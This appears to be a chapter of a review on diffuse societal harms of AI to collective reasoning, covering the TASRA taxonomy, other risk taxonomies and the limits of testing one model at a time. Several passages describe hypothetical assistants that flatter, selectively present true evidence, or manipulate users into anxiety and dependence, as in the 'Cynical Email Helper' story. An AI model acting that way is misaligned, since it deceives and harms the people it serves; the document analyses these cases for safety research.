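Including the missing figures would not necessarily help either, since the assistant could put them at the end of a long reply. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with its users, could choose true facts that support what users already think. Accuracy tests would penalise a persuasive system for inventing evidence, but not for selecting only the true evidence that supports its case.

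Accuracy scores also don't measure how much people trust a system. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time could do more harm than one that is right 70 per cent of the time if people check only the less accurate one's answers. Evans and colleagues accepted that greater trust could make the remaining falsehoods more harmful, though they thought total harm would probably still fall.

Even a well-calibrated system can deceive people about something important. For example, a system could assign 90 per cent confidence to ten claims, of which nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. It would be perfectly calibrated, yet it could have chosen the false claim strategically.

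Further problems arise when many people use the same assistant. If thousands of residents receive the same five facts, their mistakes will no longer cancel out when they vote. If parents receive one set of true facts and motorists another, the two groups may disagree about what has happened on their own roads. Grading the replies one by one would reveal neither problem. *Architecting Trust* calls measuring collective epistemic health an open problem.

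Solving any of these problems still requires accurate models. An assistant that lacks the old injury figures cannot include them, and follow-up questions help only if the answers are true. Greater accuracy can even make up for lost independence. The 101 citizens in the opening case were right about 98 per cent of the time when they judged independently, so they would do better to follow an adviser that was right 99 per cent of the time.

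However, the remaining mistakes would be harder to correct, because all 101 citizens would be wrong whenever their shared adviser was. When a majority of independent citizens is wrong, the vote is usually close, so nearly half of them still have the right answer and can argue for it.

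## Sorting societal-scale risks by accountability, 2023

Critch and Russell built TASRA, their taxonomy of June 2023, around the question of who should have prevented a harm. Grading an adviser's answers will not settle that question when all 101 citizens follow the same mistaken adviser. Critch and Russell sorted societal-scale harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately.

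Critch and Russell's paper appeared a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They observed that most research on risks of this size dealt with a single AI system whose goals had gone wrong. In 2019, Russell had modelled humanity's relationship with its machines as one human and one machine, a view he and Critch now called insufficient. Misinformation and election interference can also arise when several systems interact, or when people misuse a system that is otherwise well aligned.

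### Five questions and six types

To classify a harm that AI has caused to a whole society, a reader answers a list of yes-or-no questions in order until an answer determines its type.

| Question | Answer | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The stock market flash crash of 2010 |
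| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A surprisingly addictive open-source product |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | A popular product that causes problems and partly solves them, but only for its users |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Wilful indifference | Misinformation as a side effect of seeking profit |
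| Were they mainly acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation | AI for terrorism |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation | AI in war or law enforcement |

The taxonomy's design comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. They write the failure at the top and divide it by a condition, such as whether a cooling pump was working. The pump either was or was not working, so the two branches cover every case, however many times the engineers divide them again. Each of Critch and Russell's questions also has only two answers, so every societal-scale harm from AI must fall into one of the six types.

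This kind of completeness is easy to achieve. Their joke scheme, which sorts risks by prime-numbered days, is just as complete and needs only one question. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. A court or an auditor can confront a company that knowingly let harm happen. When a product has a larger effect than its makers expected, confronting them achieves less than changing how developers test and release such products.

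Critch and Russell faulted Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) for being incomplete. It sorts AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently. *The AI risk repository* (2024) took this scheme as the starting point for its own coding of causes. It applies the scheme to a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, and classes the danger as arising on purpose after deployment.

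The objection was that Yampolskiy presumed a single intention among a system's creators, who may not share one when several systems with different objectives interact. In the flash crash, each trading firm presumably wanted its own algorithm to make money, and none of them intended a crash. A defender of Yampolskiy could put the crash under "environment", his heading for miscellaneous causes in a system's surroundings, by treating the other firms' algorithms as part of each algorithm's surroundings. But that would give every algorithm the same label and leave the interaction that caused the damage unclassified.

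Four of Critch and Russell's five questions concern what the creators expected, what they intended or whom they served. If the taxonomy had started with these questions, it would have missed harms from technology with no unified group of creators. It covers those harms by first asking whether such a group exists. Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge in case the other five types miss something.

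### Three stories about human reasoning

Critch and Russell illustrated the first four types with short invented stories. In "The Indulging Advice Bot", an example of the "bigger than expected" type, a chatbot helps people talk about stress. During a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so its makers release an open-source version that runs offline. Over half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors", and many start to think about leaving a job or a degree. The thought would normally pass, but their friends use the same bot and are thinking the same thing, so whole groups leave together. Unemployment rises and public education suffers.

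The trial could not have shown this because it did not recruit groups of friends. Suppose that each of five friends has a 10 per cent chance of seriously considering resignation in any month, and that they act only if at least three consider it at once. If their moods are independent, they act in about 0.9 per cent of months. If instead the bot suggests the idea to all five at once in one month out of ten, they act in 10 per cent of months. A trial of people who did not know each other would record the same 10 per cent rate of considering resignation in both cases.

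The friends also reason sensibly from misleading evidence. Their agreement would be worth taking seriously if the five had reached the same conclusion separately, but they all got it from one bot. The story makes a weaker case that they were wrong, since some of them may have been right to leave, and it treats rising unemployment as proof of harm. OpenAI had a comparable experience in 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had also done well in user trials.

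"The Cynical Email Helper" is an example of "worse than expected", because the company that makes the helper has over a billion users, intends a large effect and expects a good one. The helper drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, it suggests asking to come at nine. It explains that the user is seeing Kevin until half past eight, and that there is no need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended. The helper learns from which drafts users send, and users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious, secretive and easy to offend.

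This helper might score increasingly well on a truthfulness test while damaging its users' friendships. Its warning that Julia could take offence may be groundless at first, but it becomes more accurate as people grow easier to offend.

Critch and Russell use the term "racketeering" for a system that creates new problems for its users and so makes them more reliant on it. In the story, the makers wish they had asked users, "how are you feeling about your email today?" This would have measured the product's effect on people separately from how much they used it, and might have revealed the growing anxiety. However, comparing users with non-users would have understated the harm, because people without the helper would also have been receiving guarded messages from people who had it.

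Critch and Russell discuss one technical remedy, the assistance game, a training set-up in which the system is uncertain what its user wants and learns it from the user's behaviour. Deceiving the user is then a poor strategy because it distorts the information the system learns from. But in its simplest form, the method does not deal with a system that changes what people want. For example, a user whom the system has made anxious may sincerely want more warnings. Critch and Russell acknowledge that limiting AI's impact on the human mind is difficult, particularly because people often use AI mainly to get information.

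"Harmful A/B Testing" illustrates wilful indifference. A company called X-corp has an automated system that tests variations of its product to find those that attract more users. The system learns that X-corp grows faster when its users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but X-corp never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an audit by an outside non-profit organisation. The auditors find no fault, because they cannot understand the testing system and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible.

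X-corp harms its users in much the same way as the email company, but some of its staff have noticed. The email company would move from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference" if its managers learned of the harm and did nothing, even though the harm to its users would be the same. To classify a real case, an investigator would therefore need the company's internal messages as well as data about its users.

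For cases like X-corp, Critch and Russell recommend research on interpretability, which tries to make AI systems understandable to people. This would have helped the auditors, but they could also have studied the users, for instance by checking whether people had more problems after joining. The paper does suggest that companies with many users keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being, and that outsiders continually examine these companies, as regulators examine food and drug makers. But it calls this primarily a social challenge and, within universities, a matter for social scientists, which leaves computer scientists to study the software.

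### When good advice depends on the number of listeners

Critch and Russell's most distinctive technical proposal is scope sensitivity, which means that a system should adjust its behavior to how many copies of it are running. If one bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go at once, the park is terribly crowded. A scope-sensitive bot would usually become more cautious as the number of copies grew, perhaps by recommending the park to fewer people or suggesting several different parks.

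The 101 citizens need the same protection. If only five of them follow the adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and the others judge for themselves, the majority is still right about 98 per cent of the time. With twenty followers, this falls to about 87 per cent. With forty, it falls to about 80 per cent, no better than if all 101 had followed. The advice is equally good in each case, so nobody could predict the loss without knowing the number of followers.

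Each copy of a system would have to know roughly how many others there were, which requires some communication between them. Critch and Russell suggest that human overseers who limit the size of a trial could give the copies this number. The advice bot they describe could not have met the requirement, because people could download it and use it offline. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers can count its users, but not its rivals' users in the same way.

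Even with the right number, an adviser could not always do what the park bot does. For example, it should not tell half its users that an unsafe bridge is safe for the sake of variety. It could instead present the evidence and let users draw their own conclusions. That would preserve some of their independence, but people who judge evidence badly would be wrong more often.

A second proposal was to limit a system's impact outside its proper domain. For the advice bot, developers might treat employment as a protected feature of society. The bot could estimate its impact from its own model of the world, or a trusted outside source could supply an impact score for it to learn from. The bot's own estimate would have the same problem as the penalties Amodei and colleagues considered in 2016, because one conversation about a stressful job has almost no effect on national employment. An outside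 score could include the combined effect of all its conversations, but employment changes slowly and for many reasons, so the bot would learn little about which advice to change. Critch and Russell called such methods preliminary and noted that researchers had not applied them to natural language systems.

Critch and Russell also wanted oversight of how many systems behave together, because audits of individual companies can miss harm that arises between them. One or more institutions would monitor how computing and communications systems interact around the world. They left open whether the reports should go to the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body. They suggested that companies account for their use of computing resources as they already do for money. Computing use is a poor indicator of effects on collective epistemics, since a small chatbot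 that half of all young adults consult could matter more than a far larger protein-design system. Critch and Russell expected judging the worldwide effects to require a new discipline, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

### Applying the questions to real harms

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, give propaganda bots as an example of political harm, partly because they can make an opinion look more widely held than it is. A government's own bots clearly count as state weaponisation, but a political group might instead run bots on a company's general-purpose language model. Critch and Russell's questions are about the technology's creators, and in this case the company did not intend any harm. If it expected serious misuse, the answers would put the harm under wilful indifference, even if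 the company worked hard to prevent that misuse. That label would be unfair and would draw attention away from the group running the bots. Their discussion of criminal weaponisation does cover people who repurpose somebody else's technology, although the questions do not mention users.

A social media feed that promotes whatever holds people's attention has an obvious creator, a company that expected it to have a major impact. If the company did not foresee that the feed would spread falsehoods, the harm was worse than expected. If it later found out and carried on, the harm came from wilful indifference. However, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a "survival of the most addictive", in which platforms that refuse addictive formats lose influence or go out of business. If this is right, one company's reform would achieve little, and responsibility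 is diffuse. A reader who follows the questions in order will not reach that conclusion, because the company is clearly accountable for its own feed.

The questions work least well when several companies' assistants together make people's opinions more alike. Shelby and colleagues' review includes the concern that language models spread dominant ways of thinking, which crowd out alternatives. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the public, their assistants give similar answers to a contested moral question, and people's views converge. If "the AI technology" means one assistant, each company is accountable for its own assistant, and the harm was probably worse than expected. If it means all four, nobody is accountable for the whole, and the type is diffusion of responsibility. Each company could also truthfully say that most of the convergence would have happened without its product.

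Critch and Russell do not specify how much counts as one technology, and this ambiguity affects one of their own stories. In "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people, including whether they are likely to be arrested. Employers reject applicants whom it marks as risky. Some of these people turn to theft, and police who use the same algorithm arrest more of the unemployed, which makes the predictions come true. The story appears under diffusion of responsibility, although an identifiable group of scientists created the algorithm. The paper later uses it also as an example of technology whose reach grows beyond what its creators likely intended. The taxonomy therefore guarantees that every harm has exactly one type only after someone has decided what counts as one technology, and that decision is the difficult part of classifying diffuse harm.

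### Other taxonomies of 2022 and 2023

Hendrycks and colleagues published their overview in the same month as TASRA and sorted catastrophic risks by cause. Their categories are malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These causes are close to Yampolskiy's four. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed "eroded epistemics" as a separate hazard. In the 2023 overview, most of that material appears under malicious use, as "persuasive AIs". It includes personalised disinformation, chatbots that exploit the trust of people who see them as friends, and control of trusted information by a few powerful groups. The loss of human skills appears under the AI race, because competition pushes companies to hand work to machines.

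One example from Hendrycks and colleagues does not fit this arrangement. They warn that even if fact-checking AIs work as intended, the public might come to depend on them entirely to decide what is true, which would leave people exposed to failures and hacks. Nobody in this example needs to be malicious. Yet the technical research they propose against malicious use is again anomaly detection, which would find nothing unusual if everyone relied on the same fact-checking AI and it worked reliably.

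Shelby and colleagues sorted harms by kind, as Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind did for language models. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found five themes: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal harms. Societal harms include "information harms". People often feel societal harms only indirectly, and these harms need not arise from a single incident or faulty behaviour, which is close to a definition of diffuse harm. The flattening of opinion also has a clear place in this taxonomy, and classifying it doesn't require deciding who created what.

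Shelby and colleagues also noticed that machine learning papers often cite harms to motivate technical work but less often make harm a central variable. A team could, for example, mention damage to public debate in its introduction but measure only a model's accuracy.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives epistemic processes their own heading, alongside science, cooperation, power and values. The separate heading made room for benefits as well as harms. The benefits include earlier warnings of disease outbreaks and tools that help people reason about difficult problems. Clarke and Whittlestone still found more reasons for concern than for optimism.

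Clarke and Whittlestone also explained how harm could arise without deliberate misuse. If many groups used powerful persuasion tools to promote different ideas, society might split into communities with little dialogue between them. People aware of this might then trust every source less, including the good ones. Critch and Russell would presumably classify this as diffusion of responsibility, but Clarke and Whittlestone describe how it would affect people's beliefs, which a researcher could look for.

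One of the survey's open questions is whether researchers could collect datasets to measure how far AI systems "help rather than persuade their users". Of these four works, this comes closest to proposing a test related to collective epistemics that a laboratory could run. The test would not be simple, because helping and persuading overlap. For example, the survey mentions a New York Times chatbot that helps people persuade others to get vaccinated. The test would also assess one system at a time, whereas the split between communities would come from many systems that might each get the same score.

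### From accountability to a research task

Sorting by accountability makes it possible to discuss a harm that has well-meaning creators, satisfied users and no culprit. It also led Critch and Russell to consider how many people use a system and whether those people know each other. But their first step assumes that AI has already harmed a society. This is easy to establish for a leaked weapon or a market crash, but it is the main difficulty for a gradual change in how people reason, and the taxonomy contains no method for establishing it.

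Records of past incidents do not fill this gap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation. Governance, societal impacts and threats to human agency, which researchers emphasise, together accounted for fewer than 15 per cent. Researchers may have exaggerated these broader problems. But the low figure is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because journalists report events and a slow convergence of opinion may never produce one.

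The most precise technical tasks in Critch and Russell's paper concern criminals and states. They recommend countering criminals with cryptographic research on scrambling a program so that nobody can remove its safety check. They suggest AI mediators to make war less likely, and describe a project suitable for a doctoral student. In the project, only Alice can see the goal of a video game, and only Bob has the controller. An AI called Medi suggests messages for Alice to send to Bob. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus a penalty for the attention Alice gives to writing her own messages.

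Like the Cynical Email Helper, Medi drafts messages for somebody else to send. But Medi's designers can tell from the game's score whether a message was useful, while the email company knew only whether its users had sent a message. Critch and Russell had no comparable score for how well a population reasons.

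## Why testing one model at a time misses diffuse harm

In May 2023, a month before TASRA appeared, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test every new general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The paper had 21 authors, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs and airliners rely on tests of new products, and it treated a single model as the product to test.

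In a dangerous capability evaluation, researchers test what a model could do, such as break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. In an alignment evaluation, they test whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully. A developer who gets a worrying result can postpone a training run, train a smaller model or restrict the release.

Two of the nine dangerous capabilities they listed relate to shared reasoning. One is persuasion and manipulation, which Google DeepMind was already testing with a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The other is political strategy, one sign of which would be a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had wanted safety researchers to build that forecasting skill.

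Shevlane and colleagues counted "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as an extreme harm. Yet they set aside structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Their tests could therefore detect a model that would help a propagandist damage public debate, but not similar damage that built up slowly over millions of ordinary conversations. The choice was defensible because misuse and misalignment needed new tests, and developers can act on results about their own models. They also warned that trusting test results too much could lead developers to release risky models.

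Governments soon built rules around this approach. *Under the radar* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models for "systemic risks", and that the American and British governments obtained voluntary commitments from large companies to let new national institutes test their models. Apollo Research (2024) quotes the Act's Article 51, which can class a model as having systemic risk if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", so "systemic" here describes a single model rather than a system of many models and users.

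Testing one model at a time can miss diffuse harm because the harmful response may be too rare to turn up, the effect on each user may be too small to notice, or the harm may exist only in the relations among many users.

### Too rare to turn up

Suppose an assistant gives a seriously misleading answer about voting rules in 1 of every 10,000 conversations (the numbers here are invented). If a developer tests it on 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no misleading answers is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the public has 100 million conversations with it, about 10,000 will contain the misleading answer.

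The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A much worse assistant could also get a perfect score on 1,000 prompts. By the usual statistical standard, that score is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 300,000 misleading conversations.

These figures assume that the prompts resemble what people really ask, that failures occur independently and that graders recognise bad answers. Testers can do better than random sampling if they know which situations are likely to expose a failure. Shevlane and colleagues recommended concentrating on those situations and using AI to write a wide range of test cases. Repeating tests also helps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) objects that developers and others often run a benchmark once, in a single setting, and reduce the result to one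 pass rate.

This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because testers will eventually find the failure with more and better prompts. It is also the least typical of diffuse harm. Ten thousand misled voters scattered across a large country may not change an election result unless their errors favour one side or they live where the vote is close.

### Too small to notice

Testing with more prompts will not help if the assistant affects every conversation slightly. Suppose it makes each user half a percentage point more likely to vote yes in a referendum. Nobody who read the transcripts would see anything wrong. But if 20 million users vote, about 100,000 who would otherwise have voted no will vote yes.

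A researcher could try to detect this by giving the assistant to 1,000 people and comparing them with 1,000 others. If opinion is evenly divided, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about two percentage points between the groups, enough to hide an effect of half a point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, the researcher would need about 157,000 people in each group. An ordinary experiment can therefore be far too small to detect an effect large enough to decide a referendum.

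Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite the link between social media and teenage eating disorders as a harm that people long suspected but researchers found hard to trace, even in hindsight. They warn that evaluators may miss a risk altogether when its effects are small and its causes are poorly understood.

Small effects do not always add up. If the assistant nudged half its users towards yes and half towards no, the result of the referendum would hardly change. The 100,000 votes depend on nudges in one direction, so a developer would learn more by checking for a consistent slant than by looking for individual answers that go too far.

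Small effects can also build up in one person. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) describes a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes standard safety tests, yet the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually change in a worrying way. Researchers could study this more easily than the referendum, by following a few hundred students for a year. They would have to assess the students themselves, which is unusual. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that participants in safety evaluations typically grade a model's outputs, and that such studies miss what people do with those outputs.

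### Present only between users

Even a perfect record of how each conversation affected its user could miss a harm that appears only when users are considered together. Suppose the 101 citizens replace their adviser, who was right 80 per cent of the time, with one who is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Citizens who follow the adviser | Average citizen is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong |
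|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% | 81% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% | 34% |
| 40 | 72% | 90% | Under 0.1% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% | 0% |

Individual accuracy rises as the majority vote becomes less accurate. With 40 followers, the adviser effectively decides the vote, because when it is wrong, 51 of the other 61 citizens must be right to outvote its followers.

The calculation assumes a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, a simple majority, followers who copy the adviser exactly, and other citizens who are equally skilled and make independent mistakes. The assumption of independence matters most. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so they share some errors even without AI.

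Suppose the public evidence is good on four questions out of five, and each citizen has a 70 per cent chance of being right on those. On the fifth, the evidence is misleading, and each has only a 20 per cent chance. The average citizen is still right 60 per cent of the time. But the majority is now right on nearly all the questions with good evidence and almost none of the others, or about 80 per cent overall. The adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would improve this group's accuracy. The correlation between any two citizens' answers is only about 0.17, so a modest amount of shared error is enough to reverse the result. Whether an adviser harms a group's judgement therefore depends partly on how people were forming their opinions before, which nobody can learn by testing the adviser.

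The number of advisers also matters. If three advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent and about a third of the citizens follow each one, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. Testing any one of them would give the same score as in the table. But if all three learned from similar text and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time.

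Shared errors may also be harder to correct when they come from an assistant. When a newspaper prints something misleading, its competitors can say so in public. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* points out that conversations with an assistant are private, so people have no common forum where they could notice and dispute a slant that appears in every conversation.

### Three layers of evaluation

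Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that would include users and society in safety testing. They drew on safety engineering, where specialists once examined each part of a process separately and added up the results to judge the safety of the whole. That method worked for hazardous materials in confined settings, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because parts can fail in combination even if none fails alone.

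The framework has three layers, which Weidinger and colleagues illustrate with misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and for what. At the systemic impact layer, they examine effects on public knowledge and on trust in shared media. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

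Rare failures belong mainly to the capability layer, where benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break the system can find them. The student's growing attachment belongs to the human interaction layer, and studying it requires experiments and long-term studies of users. The voting loss appears only at the systemic layer, where Weidinger and colleagues also place the growing uniformity of knowledge and creative work, and harms whose effect on a single interaction is too small to detect.

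A review of the safety evaluations applied to generative AI by October 2023 found that few tested human interaction or systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations, most of which assessed a model's outputs in isolation. Coverage was narrow even for harms with many tests. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23 per cent measured bias through associations between gender and occupation.

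Rauh and colleagues partly attribute the imbalance to habit, since AI practitioners know and favour automated benchmarks. Limited access probably contributes too, because an outsider can send prompts to a company's model through its public interface but usually cannot inspect its training data. When companies launch a model, they publish mostly capability tests, which other researchers then reuse.

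The count is limited evidence of neglect. It covers only English-language publications that report results for generative AI, so it leaves out decades of research on how newspapers, television and social media affect opinion. One good population study might also be more useful than fifty benchmarks. Still, a developer searching this collection at the end of 2023 for a ready-made test of effects on public reasoning would have found very little.

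Systemic tests fit awkwardly into Shevlane and colleagues' plan, because a new product's effects on society mostly appear after its release. Weidinger and colleagues refer to Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. Forecasts and evidence from similar technologies offer some guidance before release. Both teams also recommend releasing a system gradually and watching what happens.

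A gradual release can also mislead. A trial that gave the adviser to only 10 of the 101 citizens would show individual gains and no collective loss, so its organisers might reasonably extend access to everyone.

### Institutions that process information

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., working draft, March 2026) takes institutions as the unit of analysis and describes government as a loop with three stages. Citizens send in information by voting, petitioning or protesting, institutions turn it into decisions, and institutions then explain those decisions to the public, who can object and try again. AI can weaken the loop at any stage, even if every output from every model is acceptable.

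The clearest example is a public consultation in which officials check each participant's identity, so that nobody can submit a thousand letters under false names. Officials treat a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once most people write with an assistant, nearly all letters have these qualities, and officials can no longer tell strong feeling from a passing opinion, even though no letter is fraudulent.

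The draft identifies seven failure modes and sorts them by their relation to alignment.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who use similar models draw on a narrower range of arguments | Caused by current methods |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden what each user already thinks | Caused by current methods |
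| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more plausible submissions than they can read | Independent |
| Epistemic flood | Producing content becomes much cheaper than checking it | Independent |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators cannot reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Tied to alignment's limits |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | Caused by current methods |
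| Power concentration | Institutions come to depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | Independent |

Better alignment would do little about the independent harms. A perfectly honest and helpful assistant would still make it easy to write to an agency, so each person who wants attention has a reason to send more letters, and the queue grows for everybody. Most of the remedies are up to the agency, which could limit submissions or replace open letters with a randomly selected panel of citizens. It could also sort the letters with AI, but then any bias in the sorting would affect who gets a hearing.

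Developers have more influence over the harms that current alignment methods cause. Training that rewards safe, uncontroversial answers also narrows the ideas a model expresses, so developers could reward variety as well, though this would make its answers somewhat less consistent. Normative centralisation is harder to fix in training because it arises when a model does exactly what its developer specified. Such a model would pass an alignment test based on that specification.

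Unauditable authority falls between the two. A model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer, and technical research could make those reasons more accurate. But that research would not help an appeals office that has to review millions of automated decisions, or a court that cannot see a company's trade secrets.

The division helps show who could act on each harm, but its boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. A critic could say that an assistant that hardens its users' opinions is simply badly aligned, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that training models to flatter less would reduce the problem. They also concede that models that refuse to impersonate people would prevent the most blatant attacks in an epistemic flood.

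Their evidence is stronger for the mechanisms than for the claim that all seven failures are already visible. One case is a set of robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire in 2024. Identifiable people carried out that deception deliberately, and a safeguard on one model might have stopped it. Another case is a flood of records requests after the 2020 American election, which forced officials in Maricopa County to divert staff from running elections. Activists did this without advanced tools, so the case shows that an agency can be overwhelmed, but not that AI has made this common.

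Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also answer the objection that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet. They argue that AI may leave only years for an adjustment that once took decades, and may weaken the institutions that would have to make it. The point about speed is plausible, but the one about institutions holds only if the seven failures are already serious enough to prevent a response, which is part of what they set out to show.

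### Harms that accumulate

An institution might cope with any one of these failures but not with several at once. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks this worry into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and greater inequality; these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would cause alone; and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

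The distinctive claim is that harms can interact. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Suppose a similar attack happened while convincing fake hospital notices were circulating online, and patients ignored the real notices telling them where to go. The fake notices might do little damage on an ordinary day, and hospitals facing only the attack could redirect their patients. Together, the attack and the fake notices could cause deaths that neither would have caused alone.

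Bales assumes a scenario in which power remains divided among many people and institutions, humans can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, so an alignment test would find no rogue system. The scenario still includes what Bales calls systemic harm, which closely matches diffuse harm. Bales considers Kasirzadeh's related account of accumulating harm complementary because its framing and evidence differ.

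Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose collective control as AI takes over more work in the economy, culture and government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain the political side with an analogy to oil-funded states. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to offer them something in return. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. AI could have a similar effect if it replaces workers, officials and soldiers at the same time. No single replacement would mark when citizens lost their influence.

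Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately sets aside AI's benefits. Harms can also offset each other. For example, people who distrust everything they read online will ignore some true warnings, but they are also harder to deceive. None of these accounts includes a way to measure how far the process has gone. Still, they expose a weakness in testing each model against a separate limit for each danger. If harms compound, every model could stay below every limit while the combined harm became severe.

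A developer could reply that it should test only its own models because those are all it can change. Shevlane and colleagues similarly left out structural risks because these depend so heavily on factors outside the model. Weidinger and colleagues likewise give model developers primary responsibility for capability tests. They consider application makers best placed to study human interaction, and governments and other outsiders often best placed to assess systemic impact.

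The reply is convincing for the consultation letters, where the agency has better remedies than the developer. It is less convincing for a company that runs its own assistant, because that company also decides how quickly to expand access, what the assistant stores about each user and whether to withdraw a feature, and it holds the usage records. Weidinger and colleagues note that the same organisation often builds both the model and the product, and that data on how people use an application can support systemic evaluations.

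Such a company could find out how many of its users asked about the same referendum and whether they received the same arguments, even if it could not decide alone what to do about the findings. To include its competitors' users, somebody would have to combine data from several companies or study the voters directly.

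## What AI risk taxonomies cover, 2024–2026

A company deciding which harms to look for in its usage records can start from a published list of AI risks. By 2024 there were dozens of these lists, and they often used the same word for different things. *The AI risk repository*, by Peter Slattery of MIT and nine colleagues, combines them in one public database. The first edition, in 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. The edition published in *Patterns* in 2026 holds 1,725 from 74. Because the database records which document mentions which risk, it gives a rough idea of how often lists of AI risks mention collective epistemics.

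### Building the repository

In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for work that combined a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Two of them independently screened the titles and abstracts, using software that learns from each decision and moves likely candidates up the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. But they had also chosen four papers that any good search should find, and the software had ranked one of these several thousand records below that point. A second algorithm ranked it in the top two. Of the first 43 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts' suggestions.

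Five researchers then copied out each risk in its authors' own terms, with the page number. To sort the risks, the team tried to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changed the taxonomy where they did not fit, and repeated these steps. They went through the whole exercise twice, because some lists describe causes and others describe kinds of harm.

The causal taxonomy builds on Yampolskiy's. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these categories also has a third option, "Other".

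The domain taxonomy grew out of *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues. Their related 2021 paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, is the most cited document in the collection. The 2022 scheme has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. It separates risks already observed, such as false information, from those only anticipated, such as overreliance on a humanlike system. It has no separate entry for damage to shared reasoning, but its description of misinformation includes the risk that false beliefs on a large scale could undermine "society's shared epistemology".

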